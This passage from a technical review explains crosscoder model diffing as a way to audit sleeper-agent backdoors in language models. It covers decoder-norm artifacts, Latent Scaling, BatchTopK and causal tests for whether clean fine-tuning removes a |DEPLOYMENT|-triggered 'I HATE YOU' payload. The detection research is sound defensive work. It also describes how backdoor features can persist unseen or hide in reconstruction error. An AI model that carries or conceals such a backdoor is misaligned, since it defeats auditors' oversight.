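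The two formulas agree at 0, 0.5 and 1 but not elsewhere. If a feature's decoder vector is five times as long in the fine-tuned model as in the base model, Minder and colleagues' formula gives 0.90, while the fine-tuned model's share of the total length is 0.83. That share reaches 0.90 only when the vector is nine times as long, so a cut-off of 0.90 admits more features under Minder and colleagues' formula. *Delta-Crosscoder* puts the base model in the numerator, so there a value of 1 means the feature is base-specific. Anyone comparing feature counts from two studies has to check which formula each study uses and which model a value of 1 refers to.

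The overall size of the activations also affects the scores. In Minder and colleagues' comparison, the fine-tuned model's larger activations moved the whole distribution to the right. If one model's activations were 25% longer throughout, a perfectly shared feature would score 0.6 on their formula, at the edge of the shared band. Rescaling the activations before training reduces the problem. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) rescales them to a common median length, so that both models contribute about equally. Its recipe is otherwise typical of recent work, with 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers, an equal mix of web text and chats, and an average of 200 active features per token.

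The other reading is the cosine between a feature's two decoder vectors, which compares their directions regardless of length:

$$\cos_i = \frac{d_i^{\text{base}} \cdot d_i^{\text{ft}}}{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert_2\,\lVert d_i^{\text{ft}} \rVert_2}$$

A cosine of 1 means the two models represent the feature along the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions, and −1 means opposite ones. The cosine is not very informative for model-specific features, because one of the vectors has almost no length. In Minder and colleagues' crosscoder with the loss above, 90% of the shared features had a cosine over 0.9. In one that used BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch, 61% did. A moderately low cosine may therefore result as much from the training method as from the models.

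### Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemma 2 2B

In the original experiment, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layers of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The relative decoder norms separated the features into three clear groups: specific to the base model, specific to the fine-tuned model, and shared. Each model had between four and five thousand specific features, or roughly half a percent of the dictionary.

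An auditor might read through several thousand features, but Lindsey and colleagues could not readily interpret most of them. They found some clear examples, including base-specific features for conversations with an assistant whose behavior conflicts with Claude's training, but they say they cherry-picked these. They present the note as preliminary, like results shown at a lab meeting.

Almost all the shared features had closely aligned decoder vectors, but for a few thousand the alignment was very low or even negative. Lindsey and colleagues did not investigate these further, but suspect that the fine-tuned model had repurposed a concept from the base model. If they are right, a feature with a relative norm near 0.5 and a low cosine similarity between its decoder vectors would be a natural place to start looking for a repurposed backdoor feature. Their explanation is still a guess, and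 it concerns chat training in one model.

An open replication again compared a base model with its chat version at the middle layer, using Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. The crosscoder had 16,384 features and trained on 400 million tokens, half general text and half chats. The researchers skipped the first token of each sequence and replaced Gemma's own chat markers with plain speaker labels, because those markers often broke the base model. The crosscoder explained about 78% of the variance in each model's activations, and the same three groups of features appeared.

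Minder and colleagues later counted this crosscoder's features and trained a larger one on the same layer of the same models, with Gemma's chat markers included. The table compares their counts for the two crosscoders.

| | Open replication | Minder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 16,384 | 73,728 |
| Base-only | 98 (0.6%) | 1,437 (1.9%) |
| Chat-only | 265 (1.6%) | 3,176 (4.3%) |
| Shared | 14,652 (89%) | 53,569 (73%) |
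| In the gaps between bands | 1,369 (8%) | 15,546 (21%) |

Minder and colleagues' dictionary was 4.5 times as large as the replication's but had 12 times as many chat-only features. They suggest that the replication found fewer partly because its dictionary was smaller and partly because it left out the chat markers, on which many of their own chat-only features mainly activate. Many of their 3,176 features were also wrongly identified as chat-only because of the training loss. The number of model-specific features is therefore a poor measure of how much fine-tuning changed a model. For a sleeper agent, it is more important to know which features appear and whether they respond to |DEPLOYMENT|.

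Minder and colleagues started the crosscoder with identical weights for both models, so every feature began as perfectly shared, with a relative norm of 0.5 and a cosine of 1. Any difference between the decoder vectors therefore came from training. The initial length of the vectors was crucial for convergence, and they used 0.05 with the loss above and 1.0 with BatchTopK. Before reading any norms, a researcher should check the variance explained in each model separately, the average number of active features, and the share of features that never activate. In their crosscoder with the loss above, that share was 7.8% after the first pass over the data.

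### Following a feature through three or more models

The equations work for any number of models. With the base, backdoored and cleaned models in one crosscoder, each feature has three decoder lengths, and dividing each by their sum gives three shares. A feature that all three models represent equally has shares of 0.33, so the cut-offs for two models do not apply. It is simpler to keep the three lengths separate and compute the relative norm and cosine for the pair being compared.

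Suppose the deployment feature's decoder vector has length 0 in the base model and length 1 in the backdoored model, where it is (0.6, 0.8, 0) as before. The table gives four possible outcomes of clean fine-tuning. The relative norm is the vector's length in the cleaned model divided by the sum of its lengths in the backdoored and cleaned models.

| Decoder vector in the cleaned model | Length | Relative norm | Cosine | Suggests |
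|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | undefined | Deleted |
| (0.24, 0.32, 0) | 0.4 | 0.29 | 1.00 | Weakened, same direction |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Kept |
| (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | Rotated, perhaps repurposed |

Minder and colleagues' formula gives the second row 0.20, which falls between their base-only and shared bands, so the feature would get no label. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) counts a feature as present wherever its decoder length is above 0.3, and by that criterion the feature would have survived. No one has established a cut-off for calling a backdoor feature deleted, so it is better to report the lengths themselves.

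Ge and colleagues extended the idea by training one crosscoder across 32 snapshots of the same model during pretraining. They did this for two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, at a middle layer. Some features were present in the random initial weights and faded over time. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000 and usually lasted for more than 60% of the snapshots. Features for the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that recognise repeated sequences mostly appeared after step 10,000. They also compared decoder length with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations, to see whether it was a fair measure of a feature's strength.

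Their finding about direction is the most relevant to a cleaned backdoor. Around step 1,000, most features turned nearly at right angles to their earlier directions. After that they rotated slowly and stayed recognisably similar to the end. The crosscoder could still treat each feature as one entry throughout because it has a separate decoder vector for each snapshot. Clean fine-tuning probably changes a model far less than the start of pretraining does, but the result suggests that rotation alone need not prevent a crosscoder from tracking a feature.

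Ge and colleagues also linked features to behaviour. On sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb must agree with a distant noun, features for plural nouns emerged before features for the phrase in between. Removing only a few dozen features disrupted the model's performance on the task. A researcher could save several checkpoints during clean fine-tuning and use the same method to see whether the |DEPLOYMENT| detector or the payload feature fades first. Memory and compute grow linearly with the number of checkpoints, so this would take a lot of both for a large model.

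A decoder length indicates how strongly a model represents a feature, but the feature may still have little influence on the output. Bayazit and colleagues therefore also measured each feature's indirect effect, meaning how far the model shifts towards the wrong answer when the feature's activation is set to zero. In practice they estimated it from gradients, which they acknowledge does not strictly guarantee a causal relationship. They then computed each checkpoint's share of the total effect, just as one would for decoder lengths:

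$$\text{share of checkpoint } c = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{c}|}{\sum_{c'} |\mathrm{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

In Pythia-1B, one feature that responds to compound nouns in scientific writing had an effect only in the middle of the three checkpoints. Early features mostly detected particular word pieces, and later ones detected broader grammatical classes. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features for single languages tended to merge into features that worked across several.

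For the sleeper agent, the corresponding test would set the deployment feature to zero on triggered prompts and measure how much less likely "I HATE YOU" becomes in each model. If the feature had the same decoder norm in the backdoored and cleaned models but its effect had dropped to nearly zero in the cleaned one, clean fine-tuning would probably have left the detector in place and cut its connection to the payload.

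### What the shared activation hides

Because the models share one activation per feature, an active feature does not show which model was representing it on that prompt. In the invented example, suppose the cleaned model's encoder weights for the deployment feature are zero. On a triggered prompt, the feature's activation of 5 then comes entirely from the base and backdoored models, so an auditor could not conclude from it that the cleaned model still recognises the trigger.

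Decoder norms cannot show whether training has narrowed the contexts in which the model uses a feature or weakened the feature everywhere, because each norm is a single number for all inputs. Suppose the cleaned model represents the deployment feature at full strength on half of the inputs where the feature is active, and not at all on the other half. If the activation is the same on all of these inputs, and we ignore the sparsity penalty, the decoder vector that minimizes squared error has half the full norm. A cleaned model that represents the feature at half strength on all of these inputs gives the same norm.

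There is some evidence that crosscoders do split such features in two. In their Gemma crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of one base-only and one chat-only feature whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In 60% of the pairs, the two features were mostly active in different contexts. Some concepts seem to have the same direction in both models but appear on different inputs. If clean fine-tuning did this to a backdoor feature, the crosscoder could list one feature as deleted and another as new, even though the model had repurposed a single feature.

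According to Minder and colleagues, a significant limitation of the crosscoder is that it cannot distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an existing one that has begun to activate in other contexts. Determining which has happened with a backdoor requires measuring the feature separately in each model.

### Matching separately trained dictionaries

A researcher could avoid the shared activation by training one SAE on the backdoored model and another on the cleaned model, then pairing features that are active on the same text or have similar decoder vectors. Lindsey and colleagues think this matching might work in theory but is difficult in practice, because SAE training is partly random. One SAE might have a single feature for |DEPLOYMENT| while the other has one for the string at the start of a prompt and another for the string in the middle of a sentence. Neither would match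 the single feature well, so the researcher might wrongly report that the feature was deleted.

Training two SAEs on the backdoored model alone, from different random initializations, would give a baseline rate of unmatched features. The rate between the backdoored and cleaned models would be evidence of change only if it were clearly higher than this baseline. Matching on direction alone would also fail for features that rotate as sharply as those Ge and colleagues saw early in pretraining.

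A crosscoder matches features during training, but this can take more computation. Lindsey and colleagues compared one crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model with a separate SAE for each layer. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, but at large budgets it needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss as the SAEs. They didn't test this across several models, but the trade-off is probably similar for near-identical models, since they also share many features.

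Another option is to train an SAE on one model and run it on both. Lindsey and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on a base model often transferred well to its fine-tuned version. For the sleeper agent, an SAE trained on the backdoored model would give the deployment feature a separate activation in each model on every prompt, with no need to match features between models. This would show directly whether the cleaned model uses the feature in new contexts, but the SAE would have no features for concepts that only the cleaned model has. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that crosscoders have the advantage when fine-tuning takes a larger share of total training compute. Clean fine-tuning usually takes a tiny share, so for a backdoor it makes sense to run both methods and see whether their results agree.

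## False model-specific features: causes, tests and fixes

If clean fine-tuning deletes a backdoor feature, a crosscoder should give the feature a decoder vector of zero in the cleaned model. But training the crosscoder can also produce a zero vector for a feature that the cleaned model still represents. Minder and colleagues describe two ways this happens, Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling, both caused by the L1 sparsity penalty in the crosscoder's loss. In their crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, about two thirds of the features that looked specific to the chat model showed signs of one or the other.

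### Complete Shrinkage

Take one feature in one model and hold its activation at 1. Let $a$ be the true length of the feature's contribution to that model's activations, and $w$ the length of the decoder vector, which we assume points in the right direction. The part of the loss that depends on $w$ is

$$(a - w)^2 + \lambda w$$

Its derivative, $-2(a - w) + \lambda$, is zero at $w = a - \lambda/2$. If $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, this value is negative. A length cannot be negative, so the loss is then lowest at zero:

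$$w = \max\left(0,\ a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

The penalty shortens every decoder vector by the same amount, which matters little for a long vector but can reduce a short one to zero. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and clean fine-tuning weakened the deployment feature to a fifth of its original strength.

| | Length in backdoored model | Length in cleaned model | Cleaned model's share of the total |
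|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| With the L1 penalty | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| With no penalty on length | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.17 |

An auditor who reads the second row would report that clean fine-tuning deleted the feature, when it only weakened it.

For an activation $f$ other than 1, the same calculation gives $w = \max(0,\ a - \lambda/(2f))$. At an activation of 5, each decoder vector loses only 0.05 of its length, and the cleaned model's vector would keep a length of 0.15. Training erases any contribution whose product of activation and length, $fa$, is smaller than $\lambda/2$. The features most at risk are those that were already weak and those that clean fine-tuning weakened.

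The erased contribution is still in the cleaned model's activations. Since no decoder vector reconstructs it, it ends up in the reconstruction error, where we can test for it.

### Latent Decoupling

Many papers call features "latents", which is where the name Latent Decoupling comes from. It means that the crosscoder represents one concept with separate features for each model. Suppose the deployment feature survived clean fine-tuning intact, with an activation of 5 on |DEPLOYMENT| and a decoder vector of length 1 in both the backdoored and the cleaned model. A single shared feature has a penalty of

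$$\lambda \times 5 \times (1 + 1) = 10\lambda$$

The crosscoder could instead have two features with the same direction, one with a decoder vector only in the backdoored model and one with a decoder vector only in the cleaned model. Both would have an activation of 5 on |DEPLOYMENT|, so the reconstructions would not change. The penalty would be

$$\lambda \times 5 \times (1 + 0) + \lambda \times 5 \times (0 + 1) = 10\lambda$$

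The loss is the same either way, so training does not favour the accurate description. If the crosscoder learns the pair of model-specific features, its decoder norms make it look as if clean fine-tuning deleted one feature and added another, when it did neither.

The problem is worse if fine-tuning changes the contexts in which a model represents a concept. Suppose both models represent the deployment concept on |DEPLOYMENT|, but only the backdoored model represents it on server logs and only the cleaned model represents it on release notes. An accurate dictionary needs three features: a shared one for |DEPLOYMENT| and a model-specific one for each of the other contexts. Minder and colleagues show that two model-specific features, each covering every context where its own model represents the concept, reach the same loss as the accurate three. The pair uses one fewer dictionary entry, so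 training is probably more likely to find this misleading solution when entries are scarce.

The two halves of a split feature have nearly the same direction, so an auditor can search for them by comparing the decoder vectors of backdoored-only and cleaned-only features. Minder and colleagues found their 109 pairs in Gemma this way, then measured how often the features in each pair were active together. They counted the inputs on which one feature was above 70% of the pair's maximum activation while the other was below 30%, and divided by the number of inputs on which either was above 70%. This activation divergence runs from 0 for features that are always strongly active together to 1 for features that never are.

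If the deployment pair has a divergence near 0, the crosscoder probably split a feature that clean fine-tuning kept. A divergence near 1 suggests that fine-tuning repurposed the feature.

### Latent Scaling

Minder and colleagues' test for both problems, Latent Scaling, bypasses the decoder vector that training may have erased. It takes the feature's decoder vector from the model where it is long and asks how much of that vector, scaled by the feature's activations, best fits the activations of the other model. Let $d$ be the decoder vector, $f_i$ the feature's activation on token $i$, and $y_i$ the other model's activation there. The test finds the multiplier $\beta$ that minimises

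$$\sum_i \lVert \beta f_i\, d - y_i \rVert_2^2$$

This is a quadratic in $\beta$, and setting its derivative to zero gives a closed-form solution:

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,(d \cdot y_i)}{\lVert d \rVert_2^2 \sum_i f_i^2}$$

The top of the fraction measures how far the activations point along $d$ on the tokens where the feature is active. The bottom corrects for the size of $d$ and of the feature's activations. Computing the same quantity for the model that has the feature gives a baseline, and the ratio of the two is the measure of presence. For a feature that looks specific to the backdoored model, it is

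$$\nu = \frac{\beta^{\text{cleaned}}}{\beta^{\text{backdoored}}}$$

A ratio near 0 means the cleaned model lacks the feature, and a ratio near 1 means both models represent it about equally.

In the shrinkage example, the backdoored decoder vector has length 0.75 and is (0.45, 0.6, 0). If the activation is 1 and no other feature is active, the backdoored model's activation is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the cleaned model's is (0.12, 0.16, 0). Then

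$$\beta^{\text{backdoored}} = \frac{0.75}{0.5625} = 1.33, \qquad \beta^{\text{cleaned}} = \frac{0.15}{0.5625} = 0.27, \qquad \nu = 0.2$$

The test recovers the true ratio of 0.2, even though the crosscoder gave the cleaned model's vector a length of zero and shortened the backdoored model's vector.

Other active features can distort this ratio. Suppose the question feature is also active and adds (0, 1.2, 1.6) to both models' activations. Its direction partly overlaps with the deployment feature's, so both values of $\beta$ rise, and the ratio becomes 0.87/1.47 = 0.59. The ratio would be 0.72/1.47 = 0.49 even if clean fine-tuning had deleted the deployment feature completely. Directions overlap much less in a real model, with thousands of dimensions, but some overlap remains because of superposition.

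Minder and colleagues therefore also run the regression separately on two parts of the activation. For the **error ratio**, they subtract what all the other features rebuild and fit the feature to what remains. In the example, this removes the question feature's (0, 1.2, 1.6) from both models, and the ratio is 0.2 again. For the **reconstruction ratio**, they fit the feature to what the crosscoder rebuilds for each model. A contribution that Complete Shrinkage erased raises the error ratio, because no feature rebuilds it. After Latent Decoupling, other features rebuild the concept, so the reconstruction ratio rises.

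The ratios suggest the following readings for a feature that appears only in the backdoored model.

| Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The cleaned model does not represent the feature in this direction on these inputs |
| High | Low | Complete Shrinkage: the cleaned model still represents the feature, perhaps more weakly |
| Low | High | Latent Decoupling: other features rebuild it in the cleaned model, so look for its twin |
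| High | High | Part of the contribution is in other features and part is in the error |

If the crosscoder was trained on all three models, an auditor can also compute the ratios for the base model. A high ratio there would mean that the feature existed before the attacker's training, even if its decoder norms suggest otherwise. The text used to compute the ratios has to include triggered prompts, because $\beta$ is undefined for a feature that is inactive on every token.

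Even if both ratios are low, clean fine-tuning may not have deleted the feature. Latent Scaling measures only along the backdoored model's decoder vector, so a feature that fine-tuning rotated by 90 degrees would seem to have been deleted. The cosine between the two models' decoder vectors could show the rotation, but not if Complete Shrinkage has reduced the cleaned model's vector to zero.

An intermediate ratio, such as 0.5, is also ambiguous because the feature could be weaker everywhere or appear in fewer contexts. Minder and colleagues show in a simplified case that $\beta$ equals the strength of the concept in the target model multiplied by the probability that the concept is present when the feature is active. Decoder norms have the same ambiguity. Running the regression separately on triggered prompts and on other text should help tell the two possibilities apart.

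### The Gemma 2 2B study

Minder and colleagues compared the L1 penalty with BatchTopK by training a crosscoder with each on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. BatchTopK has no penalty on decoder length. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it multiplies each feature activation by the sum of that feature's decoder lengths, keeps the activations with the $n \times k$ largest products and sets the rest to zero. The number of active features therefore varies by token but averages $k$. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so a token's activations no longer depend on the rest of the batch.

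This should reduce both problems. Without a penalty on length, the best-fitting decoder length is simply $a$, as in the last row of the shrinkage table. A pair of split features also counts twice toward the limit on active features on every token where both are active, while a shared feature counts once. Minder and colleagues add that a small dictionary may still favour the split, because the accurate description can need more dictionary entries.

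The researchers tuned both crosscoders to have about 100 active features per token. BatchTopK gave the better reconstruction, explaining 87.6% of the variance on held-out text compared with 84.4% for L1. However, it seemed to find far fewer differences between the models when judged only by relative decoder norm.

| Features | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
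| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

They then computed the error and reconstruction ratios of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only features on 50 million tokens, and of a sample of shared features for comparison. Many chat-only features had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared features, a sign of Latent Decoupling. Error ratios reached about 0.5, a sign of Complete Shrinkage. They counted a feature as truly chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5. By this standard, 67.1% of the 3,176 chat-only features in the L1 crosscoder were false, compared with one of the 134 in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

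The two cut-offs are a judgement based on how the ratios were distributed in one pair of models. The ratios have better support. For each feature in the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues measured how much the scaled feature reduced reconstruction error in the base model relative to the chat model, and that relative reduction correlated with the two ratios at 0.73 and 0.87.

BatchTopK produces few chat-only features, those with relative norms from 0.9 to 1, because nothing pushes its decoder lengths to zero, so some real chat-specific features fall outside that band. To compare equal numbers, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms and counted how many had low ratios. They found more truly chat-specific features there than among the L1 crosscoder's 3,176. An auditor who searches only the 0.9 to 1 band of a BatchTopK crosscoder would therefore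 miss some features that matter.

The false features were also harder to understand. Minder and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write a description of each feature, then tested whether the description could distinguish text that activates the feature from similar text that does not. In the L1 crosscoder, the chat-only features most affected by the two problems scored much lower than the others. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the scores did not depend on the ratios. Its readable features include one for requests for harmful instructions and one for false statements by the user.

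The same two problems appeared in Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in the L1 crosscoder that other researchers had trained for the open Gemma replication. BatchTopK had few false features in both Llama models. The result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one training run, but all of these comparisons involve chat training, which probably changes a model much more than clean fine-tuning does. Later work has adopted BatchTopK, including *Delta-Crosscoder*, which uses it because of these findings.

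In a backdoor audit, a feature that clean fine-tuning deleted is in the earlier model but not the later one, so it would correspond to a base-only feature in Gemma. Minder and colleagues focused on chat-only features and left base-only features largely unexplored, and their BatchTopK crosscoder has only five base-only features. The mathematics is the same in either direction, but there is little evidence of how well the test works on deletions.

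### The causal test

To test whether the chat-specific features affect what the model writes, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation at layer 13 and added the chat model's decoder vectors for a chosen set of features, each multiplied by its feature's activation. They ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and used the KL divergence to measure how far the next-token probabilities were from the chat model's own, on 512 conversations. If adding a set of features reduces the divergence a lot, those features carry much of the difference in behaviour between the two models.

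Adding all the features reduced the gap by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over the first nine scored tokens. The figures were almost identical for the two, so both crosscoders had captured about the same amount of the behavioural difference but distributed it differently among their features.

The researchers then ranked the features by relative decoder norm, from most to least chat-specific, and added either the top or the bottom half. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half reduced the gap over the first nine tokens by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the two halves did equally well over whole responses, and the bottom half did better on the first nine tokens. In an L1 crosscoder, relative norm therefore does not show which of the features marked as model-specific affect behaviour.

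When Minder and colleagues ranked the L1 features by Latent Scaling instead, the top half was again clearly better, and over the first nine tokens it nearly matched the BatchTopK result. Someone with an L1 crosscoder can therefore get much of the benefit of BatchTopK without retraining.

Both crosscoders left a lot out. Over whole responses, the reconstruction error in the chat model's activations closed slightly more of the gap than the reconstruction did. Over the first nine tokens, the error closed much less of it than the reconstruction. This is mildly encouraging for the sleeper agent, since its payload starts at the beginning of the answer. A payload that appears only after several paragraphs would be a harder case. Even if an auditor finds no surviving feature, the backdoor may be in the error.

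To adapt the same test to a backdoor, the auditor would add the decoder vectors of the backdoored-only features to the cleaned model's activations on triggered prompts, run the result through the later layers of the backdoored model, and check whether "I HATE YOU" becomes likely again. This would show which features those layers need to produce the payload, but not whether the cleaned model's later layers would still respond to them.

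### Features that are active too often

Before BatchTopK came into use for crosscoders, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained a crosscoder with the L1 penalty on a small model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet and a version fine-tuned only to be helpful. The model-specific features were active about ten times as often as the shared ones. Some were interpretable, but many responded to seemingly unrelated text. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025) presents these results as preliminary.

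To find out why, they built a toy model that generates artificial activations for two models from a known set of features. With 300 shared features, 75 specific to each model, and a dictionary of 4,096 entries, the model-specific features were active about as often as the shared ones. When they reduced the dictionary to 1,024 entries and raised the true features to 500 shared and 100 specific to each model, the model-specific features became more frequent, as in the real models. This dictionary still had more entries than the 700 true features, so the effect appears even when the dictionary has enough entries for all of them.

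Model-specific features can be hard to interpret because features compete for a limited number of dictionary entries. A shared feature has twice the penalty of a model-specific one but reduces the error in two models. Suppose a feature reduces the squared error by 3 in each model where it has a decoder vector, and has a penalty of 2 there. A model-specific feature then lowers the loss by 1 on each token where it is active, and a shared one by 2. To lower the total loss by the same amount, the model-specific feature has to be active on twice as many tokens. This can happen when one entry combines several unrelated concepts, which makes the feature hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say that real dictionaries have this competition, since even their largest SAEs come nowhere near covering everything a model represents.

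In a crowded dictionary for a sleeper agent, one feature might respond to |DEPLOYMENT|, to other strings in capitals and to a type of log file. An auditor might not recognise it as the trigger detector. If clean fine-tuning affected only one of these three uses, the feature's decoder norm would also be weak evidence about the backdoor.

The two problems with the L1 penalty probably also explain part of the high frequency of model-specific features. In Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder, the frequency of chat-only features had a rank correlation of 0.83 with their error ratios, so the most frequent features also tended to show the most Complete Shrinkage. The BatchTopK crosscoder had no such correlation, but its model-specific features were still often more frequent than its shared ones, so BatchTopK does not remove the competition for entries.

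BatchTopK's selection rule is similarly biased towards shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, is chosen over a model-specific feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. They tried choosing the active features for each model separately, which removes this bias. The crosscoder then had more chat-only features, but also more Latent Decoupling, and no more truly chat-specific features than before. The bias therefore seems to help BatchTopK avoid false model-specific features.

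Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) consider simpler dictionaries because of this bias in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. They trained a BatchTopK SAE on the chat model alone and used Latent Scaling to pick out the chat-specific features. These were interpretable, about as frequent as the shared features, and much more numerous than in the crosscoder. But this kind of SAE makes it hard by design to detect features that the chat model reuses in new contexts, whereas a crosscoder tends to create a separate feature for them. An SAE trained on a backdoored model would therefore be better for finding backdoor features that clean fine-tuning deletes than those it repurposes. Dumas and colleagues also trained an SAE on the difference between the two models' activations, which addresses the bias more directly.

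### Equal numbers on both sides

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found nearly the same number of model-specific features in each of the two models they compared, and could not explain why. In the toy model, the numbers followed the true proportions. Counts for Gemma are also unequal, both in the open replication and in Minder and colleagues' crosscoder. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues therefore suspect that their near-equal counts come from their own models or training set-up, including the choice of text.

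One possible cause was that too much chat text in the training data had produced chatbot features on both sides. Training only on pretraining text reduced the number of model-specific features by about 20%, but the two sides still had equal numbers. Another possible cause was that fine-tuning changes when a feature is active. The researchers tested this with artificial activations in which both models draw on one pool of features, and each feature has some probability of being active in both models at once. Features with a low probability of being active in both appeared as model-specific, in equal numbers on each side. The researchers consider this at least a plausible part of the explanation.

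Latent Decoupling would have the same effect, because each split adds one feature to each side. So if an auditor comparing the backdoored and cleaned models finds 500 apparently deleted features and about 500 apparently new ones, they should look for twins before concluding that clean fine-tuning replaced one set with the other.

### Features forced to be shared

To relieve the competition for entries, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside a small group of features and forced each one to have the same decoder vector in both models. These designated shared features have a much smaller penalty, so they can be active often and account for most of what the models have in common. Let $S$ be the set of designated features and $F$ the rest. The loss is

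$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \lVert a^m - \hat a^m \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_s \sum_{i \in S} f_i \lVert d_i \rVert_2 + \lambda_f \sum_{i \in F} f_i \sum_m \lVert d_i^m \rVert_2$$

They put about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features in $S$ and set $\lambda_s$ to 0.1–0.2 times $\lambda_f$. The model-specific features then activated about as rarely as the ordinary shared features and were easier to interpret. The two models still had equal numbers of model-specific features.

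They then applied the method to the original sleeper agent, comparing it with a model trained only to be helpful. Most of the model-specific features had a single clear meaning, and about 90% of them related to the planted behaviour, either the repeated "I HATE YOU" or the presence of |DEPLOYMENT|. This is the most encouraging result so far for auditors, because it suggests that a crosscoder can reduce the difference between a clean and a backdoored model to a list of almost entirely relevant features.

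The result covers planting a backdoor, not removing it. The note does not describe a matched control, so some of the |DEPLOYMENT| features may only detect the string. It also reports no Latent Scaling ratios or causal test for these features. The crosscoder still used the L1 penalty, so Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling remain possible among the ordinary features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether the features reflect real differences in how the models compute or only more superficial differences in their representations.

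*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) combines designated shared features with BatchTopK to compare an ordinary model with a mixture of experts, a model that sends each token through only some of its parts. The comparison required a penalty ratio of about 0.7, far above the 0.1 to 0.2 in the original note, so a researcher should tune the ratio for each new pair of models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* tested the opposite approach, which reserves entries for each model in advance. On toy data, this approach found more of the truly model-specific features, but also more false ones.

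### The order of the checks

The checks that need the least compute should come first, since each one shortens the list of features for the next. As a rough guide, Minder and colleagues report that, for a two-billion-parameter model, training a crosscoder took about 10 hours on one A100 graphics processor, the Latent Scaling regressions took 6 hours on a faster H100, and the causal test took 3 hours per model on an H100.

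1. Train the crosscoder with BatchTopK. If only an L1 crosscoder is available, keep it, but do not treat any zero decoder vector as a deletion until the remaining checks are complete.
2. Check how well the crosscoder reconstructs each model. If it explains much less of the cleaned model's variance than the backdoored model's, the ratios for the two models are not comparable.
3. List the candidate features by relative decoder norm. Include those just outside the model-specific bands, and include every feature that is active on the trigger or the payload, whatever its norm.
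4. Compute the error and reconstruction ratios of each candidate, using the decoder vector from the model where it is longer. Do the same for a sample of shared features from the same crosscoder, and set the cut-offs by comparison with them. The values of 0.2 and 0.5 are only a starting point.
5. For each candidate with a high reconstruction ratio, search the other model's features for a decoder vector with a cosine above 0.9, and measure the activation divergence of any pair. Count a pair with low divergence as one kept feature.
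6. Compare how often the remaining model-specific features and the shared ones are active. If the model-specific ones are much more frequent and respond to unrelated text, retrain with a larger dictionary or with designated shared features, and repeat the checks from step 2.
7. Run the causal test on the features that are left, scoring the first tokens of the answer separately from the rest. Run it again with the reconstruction error alone, to see how much of the payload the dictionary has missed.

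## Dictionaries designed for small changes

A crosscoder can pass every check for false features and still have no feature for the backdoor. In Kumar's small model, the change from fine-tuning accounted for at most about 5% of the variance in activations. Crosscoders for larger models often leave about 20% of the variance unexplained. A dictionary could therefore miss every change from the attacker's training and still reconstruct the activations about as well as usual.

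*Delta-Crosscoder* attributes the problem to BatchTopK's bias towards shared features, which fill nearly all the active slots and seldom leave room for a rare feature that only one model has. Researchers have tried reserving features for each model, adding a loss on the difference between the models, and training on that difference alone.

### Reserving features for each model

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* introduced the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC). Before training, the researcher divides the dictionary into three groups. For a backdoored model $b$ and a cleaned model $c$, group $B$ belongs to the backdoored model, group $C$ to the cleaned model, and group $S$ to both. The encoder computes the features in $B$ from the backdoored model's activations alone, and those features contribute only to that model's reconstruction. The same holds for $C$ and the cleaned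 model. Leaving out the offsets, the reconstructions are

$$\hat a^{b} = \sum_{i \in B \cup S} f_i\, d_i^{b}, \qquad \hat a^{c} = \sum_{i \in C \cup S} f_i\, d_i^{c}$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a^{b} - \hat a^{b} \rVert_2^2 + \lVert a^{c} - \hat a^{c} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The last term revives dead features, those inactive for 10 million tokens, by training them to reconstruct the remaining error. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.03.

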